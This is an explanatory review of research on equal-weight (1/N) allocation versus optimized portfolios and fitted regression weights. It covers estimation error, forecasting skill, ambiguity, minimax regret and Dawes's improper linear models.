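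A small forecasting edge can be valuable if an investor can apply it to many assets at once. Under Richard Grinold's 1989 rule, the ratio of extra return to extra risk is IC × √N, where IC is the correlation between forecasts and results and N is the number of bets. An IC of 0.07 on 100 stocks therefore gives a ratio of 0.7. The rule assumes that the bets are independent. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of 0.1, 500 equal bets reduce risk only as much as about ten independent ones.

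Grinold's rule leaves out estimation error, and the 2009 break-even formula leaves out forecasting skill. Allen and colleagues combine the two, assuming that the investor knows the covariances. Let V* be the certainty-equivalent return of the best fully invested portfolio for someone who knows the true average returns, and V_ew that of an equal split. With N assets, M months of data and a risk aversion of γ, their decision rule amounts to optimizing if

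IC² > 1/M − 2γ(V* − V_ew)/(N − 1)

The term 1/M is the noise that each asset's historical average adds. The last term is what the investor gives up by splitting equally, divided by the number of assets. If an equal split is already close to the best portfolio, that term is near zero and the IC has to exceed 1/√M. This threshold is 0.13 with 60 months of data, 0.09 with 120 and 0.045 with 497. When the IC is above the threshold, adding assets helps the optimizer, because each one adds more information than noise.

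Using the 2009 data sets, Allen and colleagues find that optimization should win even if the investor has no forecasting skill. They use the whole record, up to 497 months, instead of 120 months, and the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio in hindsight. Using that Sharpe ratio is a mistake, because some of it comes from fitting noise. For the industries, their squared Sharpe ratios for the best portfolio and the equal split differ by about 0.025, slightly more than the 0.022 that the 2009 formula requires for optimization to win when the covariances are known. But fitting noise adds about 0.02 to the difference. After subtracting it, 1/N wins on the industries and the international markets, while optimization still wins on the other four data sets in their comparison.

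Their criticism of the longest data requirements is sounder. DeMiguel and colleagues kept the Sharpe ratios fixed when they calculated that 100 assets would need 12,000 months of data, but more assets usually bring more opportunities. When Allen and colleagues divided the US market into 48 industries instead of five, the average correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.58 and the best in-sample monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.16 to 0.37. Correcting for noise lowers those Sharpe ratios to roughly 0.14 and 0.30, still a large increase. The Sharpe ratio of an equal split barely changed.

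They then simulated a fund manager who picks stocks using 60 months of data. These are the monthly Sharpe ratios when the optimizer has a risk aversion of 20:

| Number of stocks | 1/N | Optimizer, IC of 0.001 | Optimizer, IC of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The optimizer does worse as the number of stocks grows if the manager has almost no skill, but it does much better with an IC of 0.07. However, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.84 is about 2.9 a year, roughly seven times that of the US stock market in Merton's data. The simulated manager does so well because the forecasts are independent across 500 stocks, which is hard to achieve in practice.

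The Sharpe ratio also does not reflect the size of the bets. With 500 stocks, the skilled manager's portfolio earns 18% a month with a standard deviation of 21.5%. For an investor with a risk aversion of 20, its certainty-equivalent return is about −28% a month, compared with about −1% for an equal split. This agrees with the decision rule, which requires an IC of about 0.13 with 60 months of data. The skilled manager picks good proportions but bets far too much, as the plug-in investor did in the previous section. Allen and colleagues report healthy certainty-equivalent returns for portfolios built with a risk aversion of 60, but their figures match an investor whose own risk aversion is about 5. Such an investor benefits from setting the optimizer's risk aversion much higher than his own.

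### Small edges in real stock markets

Allen and colleagues also tested real forecasts on 1,500 to 3,000 stocks at a time in Asia (excluding Japan), Europe and the US. They used seven published predictors, such as dividend yield, recent price gains and changes in analysts' earnings forecasts. For each predictor they fitted one regression per region, starting with data from 1990 to 1999, and then forecast returns month by month until 2014. They subtracted trading costs of 0.5% and capped each position at what a $500 million fund could realistically trade.

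The forecasts were poor. Their out-of-sample correlations with actual returns ranged from −0.022 to 0.030, and five of the 21 were negative. The optimized portfolios nevertheless had higher monthly Sharpe ratios than 1/N in 20 of the 21 cases:

| Region | 1/N | Minimum variance, no forecasts | Range across the seven predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia without Japan | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
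| Europe | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| US | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.30 |

Allen and colleagues take this as proof that a little forecasting skill is enough. But minimum variance, which uses no return forecasts, captured most of the gain, and in the US it beat all seven predictors. Forecasts raised the Sharpe ratio above that of minimum variance in only eight of the 21 cases. The predictor based on changes in earnings forecasts did help in Asia and Europe, but the results suggest that most of the advantage over 1/N came from knowing which stocks were risky and which moved together. Few of the US differences were statistically significant.

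Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Comment*, object that the theory ignores most of the estimation error, because it assumes that the investor has the right model and knows the covariances. They ran their own simulations with 5 to 500 stocks. When the only constraint was that the weights sum to one, an optimizer with an IC of 0.1 still lost to equal weighting. It needed an IC of about 0.3 or more to win, which corresponds to getting the direction right 65% of the time. In another simulation by New Frontier Advisors, Michaud's firm, the best possible portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, an equal split had 0.35 and the average optimized portfolio had 0.30. Optimizing could therefore improve on the equal split by at most 0.02, and on average it did worse by 0.05.

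As Collins recounts, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell replied that they had not left these errors out, and that they used richer data than many other comparisons. They did estimate the covariances in one simulation, and the Sharpe ratio with 500 stocks fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. But they used a single-index model, which assumes that stocks move together only because they all respond to the market. They had generated the returns from the same kind of model, so the simulation could not show what happens when the model is wrong. Minimum variance still did well in their test on real stocks, where the model could be wrong.

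Much of the gap between 0.07 and 0.3 probably comes from how each side estimates risk. An investor who estimates the risk of 500 stocks directly needs 125,250 variances and covariances, but twenty years of monthly data provide only 120,000 returns. A single-index model requires only about 1,000 estimates. An investor with a good risk model can therefore profit from weaker forecasts.

### Lucky strategies and favorable data

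Researchers have proposed so many ways of beating 1/N that some will appear to succeed by chance. If 2,000 strategies were all as good as an equal split, about 100 would still appear different from it in a test at the 5% level. Hsu, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Asset allocation strategies, data snooping, and the 1 / N rule*, corrected for this with tests based on Halbert White's "Reality Check", which compare the best strategy's lead over the benchmark with the lead the luckiest strategy would have if all were only as good as the benchmark. They examined 16 basic strategies, 126 that learn from past performance and nearly 2,000 extended ones. Some beat 1/N in ordinary tests, but few or none did after the correction.

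LeCompte's *Hard to Beat Equal Weighting?* describes a 2016 version of the study, which tested 23 basic strategies on seven data sets. Before the correction, the best strategy usually beat 1/N by a wide margin, but which strategy was best varied by data set. After the correction, with trading costs of 0.05%, a few basic strategies still beat 1/N on two data sets, both made up of US stocks grouped by company size and price relative to book value. With costs of 0.5%, basic strategies beat 1/N on only one of those two.

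Correcting for thousands of strategies can also hide a real but modest advantage. The 2016 version estimated everything from the previous 60 months, the practice that Kritzman and his co-authors criticize. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust reported winners, but it is weaker evidence about an optimizer with better inputs.

*Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive* (Li, 2016) tested 13 optimizing rules, all reported by their inventors to beat 1/N, on two kinds of data. All 13 had a higher Sharpe ratio and certainty-equivalent return than an equal split on 25 portfolios of US stocks grouped by size and book value, a standard data set in this research. Li then drew about 6,000 data sets at random from individual US stocks. None of the rules significantly beat 1/N on more than 10% of these, and most were significantly worse on average.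 Using all past data instead of a fixed window did not change this conclusion, so short samples cannot be the whole explanation.

The standard portfolios favor an optimizer because researchers group stocks by features already known to go with different average returns, which does part of the forecasting before the test starts. Collins cites Valeriy Zakamulin's finding that optimizers do well on these data because low-volatility stocks have outperformed in them. Collins sees nothing wrong with profiting from such a pattern, but notes that a simpler rule might profit from it too.

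Li also calculated how the loss from using an equal split depends on returns and volatility. The loss quadruples if every expected return doubles, since the differences between assets double too, and falls to a quarter if every volatility doubles. This is one more reason to doubt Gelmini and Uberti's suggestion that higher volatility explains the optimizers' recent wins.

Li used these relationships to build a strategy that switches between an optimizer and 1/N, depending on the average size and spread of recent returns, volatilities and correlations. Across the 6,000 data sets, switching significantly beat both 1/N and the original optimizer for all 13 rules. Hsu and colleagues' warning also applies to this strategy, because it is new and its inventor tested it on historical data.

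An equal split also requires some judgment, since someone has to decide what counts as one option. Markowitz admitted that he had split his own retirement contributions fifty-fifty between stocks and bonds. If he had counted three stock funds and two bond funds as five options, the same rule would have put 60% in stocks. Collins notes that in most of these studies, relatively sophisticated people choose the list of assets.

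### Forecasts of return and forecasts of risk

Chen and Cai's 2025 test used cryptocurrencies, whose prices are extremely volatile. They forecast returns with either a deep-learning model or historical averages. They estimated covariances with either historical data or a model that updates as volatility changes. They rebalanced daily or weekly, charged 0.5% for trading and considered risk aversions from 1 to 10. They scored each strategy by the fee an investor would pay to switch to it from 1/N.

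Most portfolios that used only risk estimates beat 1/N, but those that used return forecasts lost to it, even when the optimizer accounted for trading costs. The more elaborate forecasts did worse than simple historical estimates, mainly because they changed so often that the investor had to trade much more. The study therefore supports the defenders of optimization on covariances and the defenders of 1/N on expected returns.

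Another way to limit estimation errors is to optimize over fewer assets. In *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins (2025) choose the number of assets before calculating any weights, by balancing the opportunities an extra asset brings against the extra quantities to estimate.

Neither side claims that optimization can make up for uninformative forecasts. Allen and colleagues' own simulations show 1/N beating every alternative when the manager has almost no skill, and CFA Institute's practitioner summary, *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (2019), advises investors with so little skill to use equal weights. Kritzman and his co-authors reject 1/N because they believe investors nearly always know something useful, if only that stocks should earn more than cash over the long run. The case for an equal split is strongest when the options look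 similar in advance and forecasts provide little information about how their returns or risks differ. If the risks clearly differ and an investor can estimate them well, a portfolio can beat 1/N even if it ignores expected returns.

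## Conditions under which an equal split is the best choice

In the tests described so far, 1/N did well mainly because optimizers make expensive mistakes. Researchers have also proved that an equal split is the best choice for investors who cannot tell the assets apart, in markets where a single factor drives every return, and under two methods of deciding without trustworthy probabilities.

### Exchangeable beliefs

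Paul Samuelson proved in 1967 that a risk-averse investor can do no better than 1/N when their beliefs about a group of assets are exchangeable. Beliefs are exchangeable if they would stay the same after the assets' labels were swapped.

If an investor can't tell two assets apart, a 70/30 split is just as good as a 30/70 split, because swapping the labels turns one into the other. The average of these two portfolios is 50/50. A risk-averse investor likes the average of two outcomes at least as much as a coin toss between them, so 50/50 is at least as good as 70/30. The same argument works for N assets, because averaging a portfolio over every ordering of its weights always gives 1/N in each asset.

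Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, proves a mean-variance version that allows for uncertainty about expected returns and covariances. The investor's risk is the expected covariance matrix plus the covariance of their beliefs about the means. If the investor's beliefs are exchangeable, every asset has the same expected return and the same variance, and every pair has the same covariance. Markowitz's formula then gives all assets equal weight, whatever the investor's risk aversion.

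An equal split can be the best choice even when the investor is certain that the assets differ. Suppose one of two assets will return 10% and the other 2%, and the investor has no idea which is which. Putting everything in one asset gives an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while splitting the money equally gives 6% for certain. But an investor who cares only about the expected return has no reason to prefer the split. The same is true of funders who want the greatest expected benefit, unless diminishing returns give them a separate reason to spread their money.

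The theorem no longer applies when the investor knows something that distinguishes the assets. Suppose the investor knows each asset's volatility but has exchangeable beliefs about the assets' returns divided by their volatilities. Noguer i Alonso proves that the best weights are then inversely proportional to volatility. For two assets with volatilities of 10% and 20%, the weights are two thirds and one third.

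Beliefs can also be exchangeable only within groups. An investor choosing among three stock funds and two bond funds may be unable to rank the funds within either group, yet know that stocks and bonds behave differently. Samuelson's argument then implies equal shares within each group, but it doesn't determine the split between stocks and bonds. Similarly, a funder who has views about the fields but cannot rank the agendas within each one must still decide how much each field should get.

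### One common factor

An equal split can also be nearly optimal when the assets are visibly different. Yuan and Zhou assume that the excess return on asset i is

R_i = β_i F + ε_i

F is the excess return on a factor that affects every asset, such as the stock market as a whole. β_i (beta) is the asset's sensitivity to that factor, and ε_i is noise with a mean of zero. In the simplest version of the assumptions, the noise is uncorrelated across assets and its variance is at most σ²_max. The average beta must also converge to a positive number as the number of assets grows.

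An equal split then earns the average beta times F, plus the average of the noise terms. The variance of that average is at most σ²_max/N, so it shrinks towards zero as assets are added, leaving only a multiple of F. Multiplying F by the average beta scales return and risk in the same proportion, so the portfolio's Sharpe ratio approaches that of F, which is the highest available, without the investor having to estimate anything.

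An equal split can perform almost as well as the best portfolio even when the optimal weights are far from equal. For example, 100 assets might all have a beta of 1 to a factor that earns 8% a year with a standard deviation of 20%. Half of the assets have noise of 20% a year and half have noise of 40%. The best portfolio puts four times as much in each less noisy asset as in each noisier one, and its Sharpe ratio is 0.397, compared with 0.395 for an equal split.

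Yuan and Zhou simulated how fast 1/N improves, using betas and noise levels based on 25 US stock portfolios from 1926 to 2022. They set the highest possible yearly Sharpe ratio at 0.5.

| Number of assets | 1/N | 1/N, spread of betas doubled | 1/N, spread of noise levels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.407 | 0.384 | 0.341 |
| 10 | 0.442 | 0.429 | 0.386 |
| 25 | 0.475 | 0.470 | 0.444 |
| 50 | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.475 |
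| 100 | 0.497 | 0.493 | 0.495 |

They also tested 1/N on S&P 500 stocks from 1957 to 2021. Equal splits of 25 randomly chosen stocks had an average yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 before trading costs, against 0.49 for the index. But when they sorted the 500 stocks by company size into 10, 25, 50 or 100 portfolios, the best combination of those portfolios in hindsight had a Sharpe ratio between 0.97 and 1.63. They conclude that a single factor does not explain S&P 500 returns. Much of the gap between these ratios and 0.55 comes from overfitting, but their conclusion holds because all four ratios are still between 0.8 and 0.9 after correcting for it.

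The proof fails if several factors earn separate rewards, because an equal split holds them in arbitrary proportions. It also fails if some assets earn more than their betas explain. Yuan and Zhou tested this with 151 "anomalies", trading patterns that have earned more than the market's risk seems to justify. Each month they chose the 5% of anomalies with the best record over the previous ten years and combined them with an equal split of all stocks. Over the period from 1983 to 2021, this raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.73 to 1.97. An investor in 1983 could not have matched this result, because researchers had not yet discovered many of the patterns, and Yuan and Zhou warn that such profits tend to fade.

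This argument for 1/N depends more on financial markets than the others do. It assumes that an asset's expected return matches its exposure to a shared risk, which is plausible for stocks because investors bid up the price of any stock that offers a higher return than its risk warrants. Research agendas have no market price that would bring their expected value per dollar into line.

### Extreme ambiguity

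Economists call it ambiguity when a decision maker cannot settle on one set of probabilities. An investor might have a best guess about the distribution of returns but also take seriously every distribution within some distance κ of it. A cautious investor could choose the portfolio with the best worst-case result across these distributions. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) prove in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* that this portfolio approaches 1/N as κ grows.

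They measure the distance between two distributions by how far returns have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. For several common measures of risk, the worst-case risk of a portfolio with weights w is then

risk under the best guess + Cκ‖w‖

C is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk. In the version closest to Markowitz's, ‖w‖ is √(w₁² + … + w_N²), the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The best guess determines the portfolio when κ is small, but when κ is large the other term dominates, and the investor should make ‖w‖ as small as possible. Equal weights do this if the weights have to sum to one. With seven assets, ‖w‖ is 0.38 for an equal split and 1 for a portfolio with everything in one asset.

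The worst case depends on ‖w‖ because κ limits the total error. If all the money is in one asset, the whole error can fall on that asset. With an equal split, the worst-case error spreads over all N assets, so the portfolio loses less.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* applies the theorem to charitable donations. A commenter asked whether the only benefit is lower variance, and the author thought it might be. But the argument also works for someone who ignores variance and wants the highest worst-case expected return, which is w′μ − κ‖w‖. Suppose two options have estimated returns of 8% and 4%, and short selling isn't allowed. The investor should put everything in the better option if κ is 4 points or less, 65% if κ is 10 points, and 54% if κ is 40 points. So the split becomes nearly equal only when the possible error is many times larger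 than the estimated difference.

Pflug and colleagues also ran the calculation on 151 weekly returns from seven indices, including US, European, Japanese and Chinese stocks, US Treasury bonds and gold. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst outcomes, an exactly equal split became the best portfolio once κ reached 0.026, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.37 percentage points in each index's weekly return. The average of 151 weekly returns has a standard error of 0.23 points for an index with a volatility of 20% a year, so "extreme" ambiguity may not be far from the ordinary uncertainty of a short record.

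The result depends on being equally unsure about every asset. If the plausible errors for one of two assets are twice as large, the quantity to minimize becomes √(w₁² + 4w₂²), and the split tends to 80/20. The forum post states this assumption clearly and includes a guess that unequal ambiguity might lead to shares inversely proportional to each asset's ambiguity. With this measure of distance, the shares are inversely proportional to the square of the ambiguity. *Portfolio selection under ambiguity and under-diversification puzzles*, from the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, describes a related two-asset model in which differences in ambiguity between home and foreign markets can lead an investor to favor one of them heavily.

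The investor must also be unable to stay out of risky assets. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, extend the theorem to investors who maximize expected utility, and prove that the portfolio tends to the permitted choice with the smallest ‖w‖. That choice is an equal split if the investor must put a certain total into risky assets, and no risky assets at all if the investor may hold none. The forum post's claim that a very uncertain donor should keep only about 1/N of the money therefore holds if keeping the money is as ambiguous as giving it away. If the donor knows fairly well what keeping it would achieve, the same result implies that the donor should keep nearly all of it.

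Deep uncertainty does not always favor spreading money across assets. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately, which leaves doubt only about how the assets move together. In the worst case they all fall at once, and the portfolio's volatility is the weighted average of the individual volatilities. Diversifying then no longer reduces risk, so an investor who plans for the worst case should put everything in the best asset.

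### Minimax regret

Markowitz explained that he split his retirement money equally to minimize his future regret. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the best option's payoff and the chosen option's payoff. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose each of N options pays between 0 and 1 per unit of money, and nothing more is known. An investor puts a fraction x_i in option i. If i is the best option, regret is largest when i pays 1 and all the others pay 0. The investor then receives x_i instead of 1, so the regret is 1 − x_i. This is largest for the option with the smallest share, so the investor minimizes the worst-case regret by making the smallest share as large as possible, which means making all the shares equal.

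This protection weakens as options are added. The worst regret of an equal split is 1 − 1/N, compared with 1 for putting everything in one option, so splitting reduces the worst regret by half with two options but by only 5% with twenty.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, developed this approach for choosing medical treatments and public policies. In Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, option A pays between L_A and U_A, and option B between L_B and U_B. If either could turn out to be better, the share that should go to B is

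(U_B − L_A)/[(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

The numerator is the most the investor could lose by choosing A when B is better. The other term in the denominator is the most the investor could lose by choosing B when A is better. If A pays between 0 and 2 and B pays between 0 and 1, A gets two thirds and B gets one third. The worst regret is then 2/3 whichever option is better. An equal split has a worst regret of 1, the same as putting everything in A, because it minimizes the worst regret only when the two potential losses are equal. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that the rule gives everything to one option only if that option is certain to be at least as good.

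The maximin rule, which is based only on the worst possible payoff, puts everything in the option with the higher lower bound instead of diversifying. Pflug and colleagues also plan for the worst case, but they reach an equal split because κ limits how much can go wrong in total, whereas in Manski's setting every option can hit its lower bound at once.

Critics object that minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is. In the example above, A gets two thirds of the money whether its chance of yielding 2 is one half or one in a million. The split therefore depends on the upper bounds, which are often the hardest part to judge. If someone sets an agenda's upper bound at ten times that of its only rival, and both lower bounds are zero, minimax regret gives that agenda 10/11 of the budget.

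Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse a decision. Suppose an investor must pick a single option, and there are two possible states of the world:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst regret, A and B only | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −2 | 6 | not available | 6 |

The rule selects A when C is unavailable and B when C is available, although nothing about A or B has changed. Defenders of the rule can reply that C reveals an opportunity the investor would regret missing. But a budget that changes because someone lists another unattractive option is hard to justify to anyone else.

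Sometimes the investor has some data, but even an unlimited amount of it would not identify the best option. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that infinitely many decision rules can then achieve the same minimum worst-case regret, so this criterion does not settle which rule to use. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) uses the square of regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The best rule then always splits, however narrow the remaining uncertainty, unlike in earlier results with ordinary regret.

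Manski accepts that no criterion can identify the optimal action when several options might be best, and claims only that minimax regret is reasonable. He also offers an argument for splitting that depends less on the criterion. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses planners who treat one group of people after another. Trying both treatments on the early groups provides evidence about which is better, so the planner can shift later groups towards the better one. The value of this evidence depends on how soon results arrive and how clearly they distinguish the options.

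### The cost of small departures

None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly. Noguer i Alonso proves that 1/N has the highest possible Sharpe ratio only if every asset's expected excess return is proportional to its covariance with the equally weighted portfolio. If an investor's beliefs about expected returns are spread over a continuous range, the investor assigns zero probability to this condition holding exactly.

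He also proves that small departures from the ideal pattern reduce performance only slightly. If expected returns differ from that pattern by an amount ε, the squared Sharpe ratio falls short of the best possible by a fraction that grows with ε², so halving a small departure cuts the loss to about a quarter. This happens because performance is nearly flat around its peak.

The size of the loss also depends on correlations. Suppose all N assets have the same volatility, every pair has correlation ρ, and expected excess returns have an average of m and a standard deviation of s across assets. An equal split then has a squared Sharpe ratio equal to this fraction of the best possible:

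1/(1 + k s²/m²), where k = [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ)

For ten assets with an average expected excess return of 8%, the loss in the Sharpe ratio itself is:

| Spread of expected returns (s) | Loss if uncorrelated | Loss if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 8% |
| 2 points | 3% | 23% |
| 4 points | 11% | 48% |

Noguer i Alonso sums up his two results as "Never optimal, rarely costly". The last column shows that "rarely costly" is too optimistic for correlated assets, because 1/N excludes the low-risk long-short trades that correlation makes possible.

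However, few investors know the expected returns well enough to exploit this, and the plug-in rule has its own losses from estimation error. An investor who is unsure which loss is larger can put some money in each portfolio.

### Mixing an equal split with an optimized portfolio

Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou studied this compromise in *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011). The investor puts a share λ in the plug-in portfolio and the rest in 1/N. The calculation is simple if the investor knows the covariances and chooses the best total amount for the equal split. Let B be the certainty-equivalent return that 1/N loses by ignoring the differences between assets, and V the average loss of the plug-in rule from estimation error. The errors in the plug-in weights average out to zero, so the expected loss of the mixture is

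λ²V + (1 − λ)²B

This is smallest when λ = B/(B + V). Substituting the losses from the 2009 break-even formula gives

λ = (S* ² − S_ew²)/(S* ² − S_ew² + N/M)

As before, S* and S_ew are the Sharpe ratios of the best portfolio and the equal split, and M is the number of months of data. Like the shrinkage factor, the formula divides the real differences between assets by the sum of those differences and the noise.

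With 25 assets and the Sharpe ratios that gave a break-even point of 4,324 months, the best share to put in the plug-in portfolio is 3% with 120 months of data, 5% with 240, 22% with 1,200 and 50% with 4,324. This share is much higher when an equal split is a poor portfolio. If the best monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.40 and the equal split achieves only 0.20, the best share with 120 months of data is 37%.

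At the best λ, the mixture has a lower expected loss than either portfolio alone. Its loss is BV/(B + V), which is half of each portfolio's loss when B and V are equal. It removes a fraction λ of the equal split's expected loss, which is only 3% in the first example with 120 months of data. A mixture still beats 1/N as long as λ is less than twice its best value. In that example the limit is a little over 5%, so an investor who put 10% in the plug-in portfolio would do worse than with an equal split.

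Yuan and Zhou derive the share that maximizes the Sharpe ratio when the investor has to estimate the covariances as well. Writing η for N/M and σ_ew for the standard deviation of the equal split's return, it is

λ = 1/(1 + ηS_ew(1 + S* ²)/[γ(1 − η)²σ_ew(S* ² − S_ew²)])

The share in the plug-in portfolio approaches zero when there are almost as many assets as months of data, and approaches one when there are far more months than assets. But both formulas require an investor to estimate S* and S_ew, and errors in those estimates reduce the gain. In Tu and Zhou's simulations with 25 assets, the mixture beat 1/N with 240 months of data but not with 120.

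Yuan and Zhou also tested mixtures on US stocks grouped by company size. They used 360 months of data to set the weights and measured returns from 2003 to early 2022. One mixture combined 1/N with the plug-in portfolio and the other combined it with minimum variance. The yearly Sharpe ratios were:

| Number of portfolios | 1/N | Plug-in | Plug-in mixture | Minimum variance | Minimum-variance mixture |
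|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Only the minimum-variance mixture with 20 portfolios clearly beat both of the rules it combined. Even that result could be luck, because with nineteen years of returns each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.23. In most other cases, the mixture performed between the two rules or level with the better one. Mixing mainly limited the loss from choosing the wrong rule. With 50 portfolios, for example, the plug-in rule's Sharpe ratio was 0.29 below that of 1/N, and the mixture cut the shortfall to 0.13. Yuan and Zhou add that the mixtures did worse with less than 360 months of data.

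## Equal weights in prediction: test scores and economic forecasts

Estimation error also affects weights outside investing. A university ranking applicants must decide how much each test score should count, and an economist with several growth forecasts must decide how much weight to give each one. In both cases, equal weights often predict new outcomes as well as weights fitted to past outcomes, and sometimes better.

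### Simple formulas against experts and regression

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert judgment with statistical formulas using the same information. The formulas predicted better. They were linear, meaning that they multiplied each predictor by a weight and added up the results. Regression, the usual way to set the weights, finds the ones that best fit past outcomes. It is a plug-in rule, like the one for portfolios.

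Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes formulas whose weights are not fitted to outcomes. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tested such formulas on five examples in 1974. They put all the predictors on a common scale so that a test with scores up to 800 would not outweigh a grade average of at most 4. They decided in advance whether a higher value of each predictor should raise or lower the prediction. Then they either gave every predictor the same weight or drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each example.

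These are the correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
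| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

In the first example, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed 861 psychiatric patients from 11 personality-test scores. The next two examples used the same 90 graduate students and the same ten predictors, and differed only in the judges. In the fourth, the task was to predict faculty ratings of 111 students from an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. In the last example, people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses by a formula.

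Equal weights did better than the average judge every time. They also beat regression on new cases for the student grades and the faculty ratings. The average judge's figure of 0.19 for the faculty ratings is shaky because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

Regression clearly beat equal weights on the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 patients per predictor. For the student grades, it had nine students per predictor. Dawes estimates that regression overtakes equal weights at about 15 to 20 observations per predictor, though the number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors are correlated. The plug-in rule needs far more data, centuries of it for a portfolio of 25 stocks, because past returns predict future returns much less well than test scores predict grades.

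Dawes and Corrigan also fitted formulas to the judges' own predictions. These formulas predicted better than the judges did, and psychologists had thought this was because each formula captured the judge's expertise while removing day-to-day inconsistency. But random weights did slightly better than the judges' weights on average across the five examples, so the judges' ideas about which predictors mattered most seem to have added little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already reported that random formulas beat real judges.

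### Why the exact weights matter so little

When two predictors rise and fall together, giving too much weight to one and too little to the other hardly changes the total. Suppose a formula has k predictors on a common scale, and every pair has correlation r. The best weights vary from predictor to predictor, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of their average. Replacing them all with their average loses this share of the variation that the best formula explains:

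(1 − r)c²/[(1 − r)(1 + c²) + rk]

With five predictors and c = 0.5, the loss is 20% if the predictors are uncorrelated, 7% if r = 0.3 and 4% if r = 0.5. In the last case, switching to equal weights would lower the correlation between a formula's predictions and the outcome from 0.60 to about 0.59.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, makes a similar argument for uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer puts the average loss from equal weights at 1/96 of the total variance for each predictor. The correct figure is 1/48, the variance of a number spread evenly over a range of 0.5. Three predictors therefore lose about 6% of the total variance instead of 3%. The result cannot apply to many more predictors than that, because four uncorrelated predictors with such large weights would on average explain more than 100% of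 the variance.

In the previous section, correlation increased the loss from splitting a portfolio equally, but here it reduces the loss from equal weights. The results differ because the portfolio example fixed the spread of expected returns, so higher correlation called for larger long-short positions, while the formula above fixes the spread of the best weights.

Equal weights can do just as badly in prediction if strongly correlated predictors differ in how well they predict. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome. The best weights are 1 and −0.5, which give a correlation of 0.67 with the outcome. Equal weights give 0.47, which is worse than using the first test alone. Wainer advises dropping predictors whose direction is unclear and investigating any whose fitted weight stays negative.

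Wainer also claims that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the best weights are known, though he notes that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had disagreed in 1975 for large samples. The psychiatric data support their view. With 861 patients, equal weights lowered the correlation from 0.46 to 0.34, which explains just over half as much of the variation.

### What people still have to supply

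To use an equally weighted formula, someone must choose relevant predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that experts are good at this and bad at combining the information afterwards. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

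Getting the direction of a predictor's weight wrong reduces accuracy much more than getting its size wrong. If ten predictors each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their equally weighted total has a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome. If three of the weights have the wrong sign, that correlation falls to 0.36, and if five do, it falls to zero.

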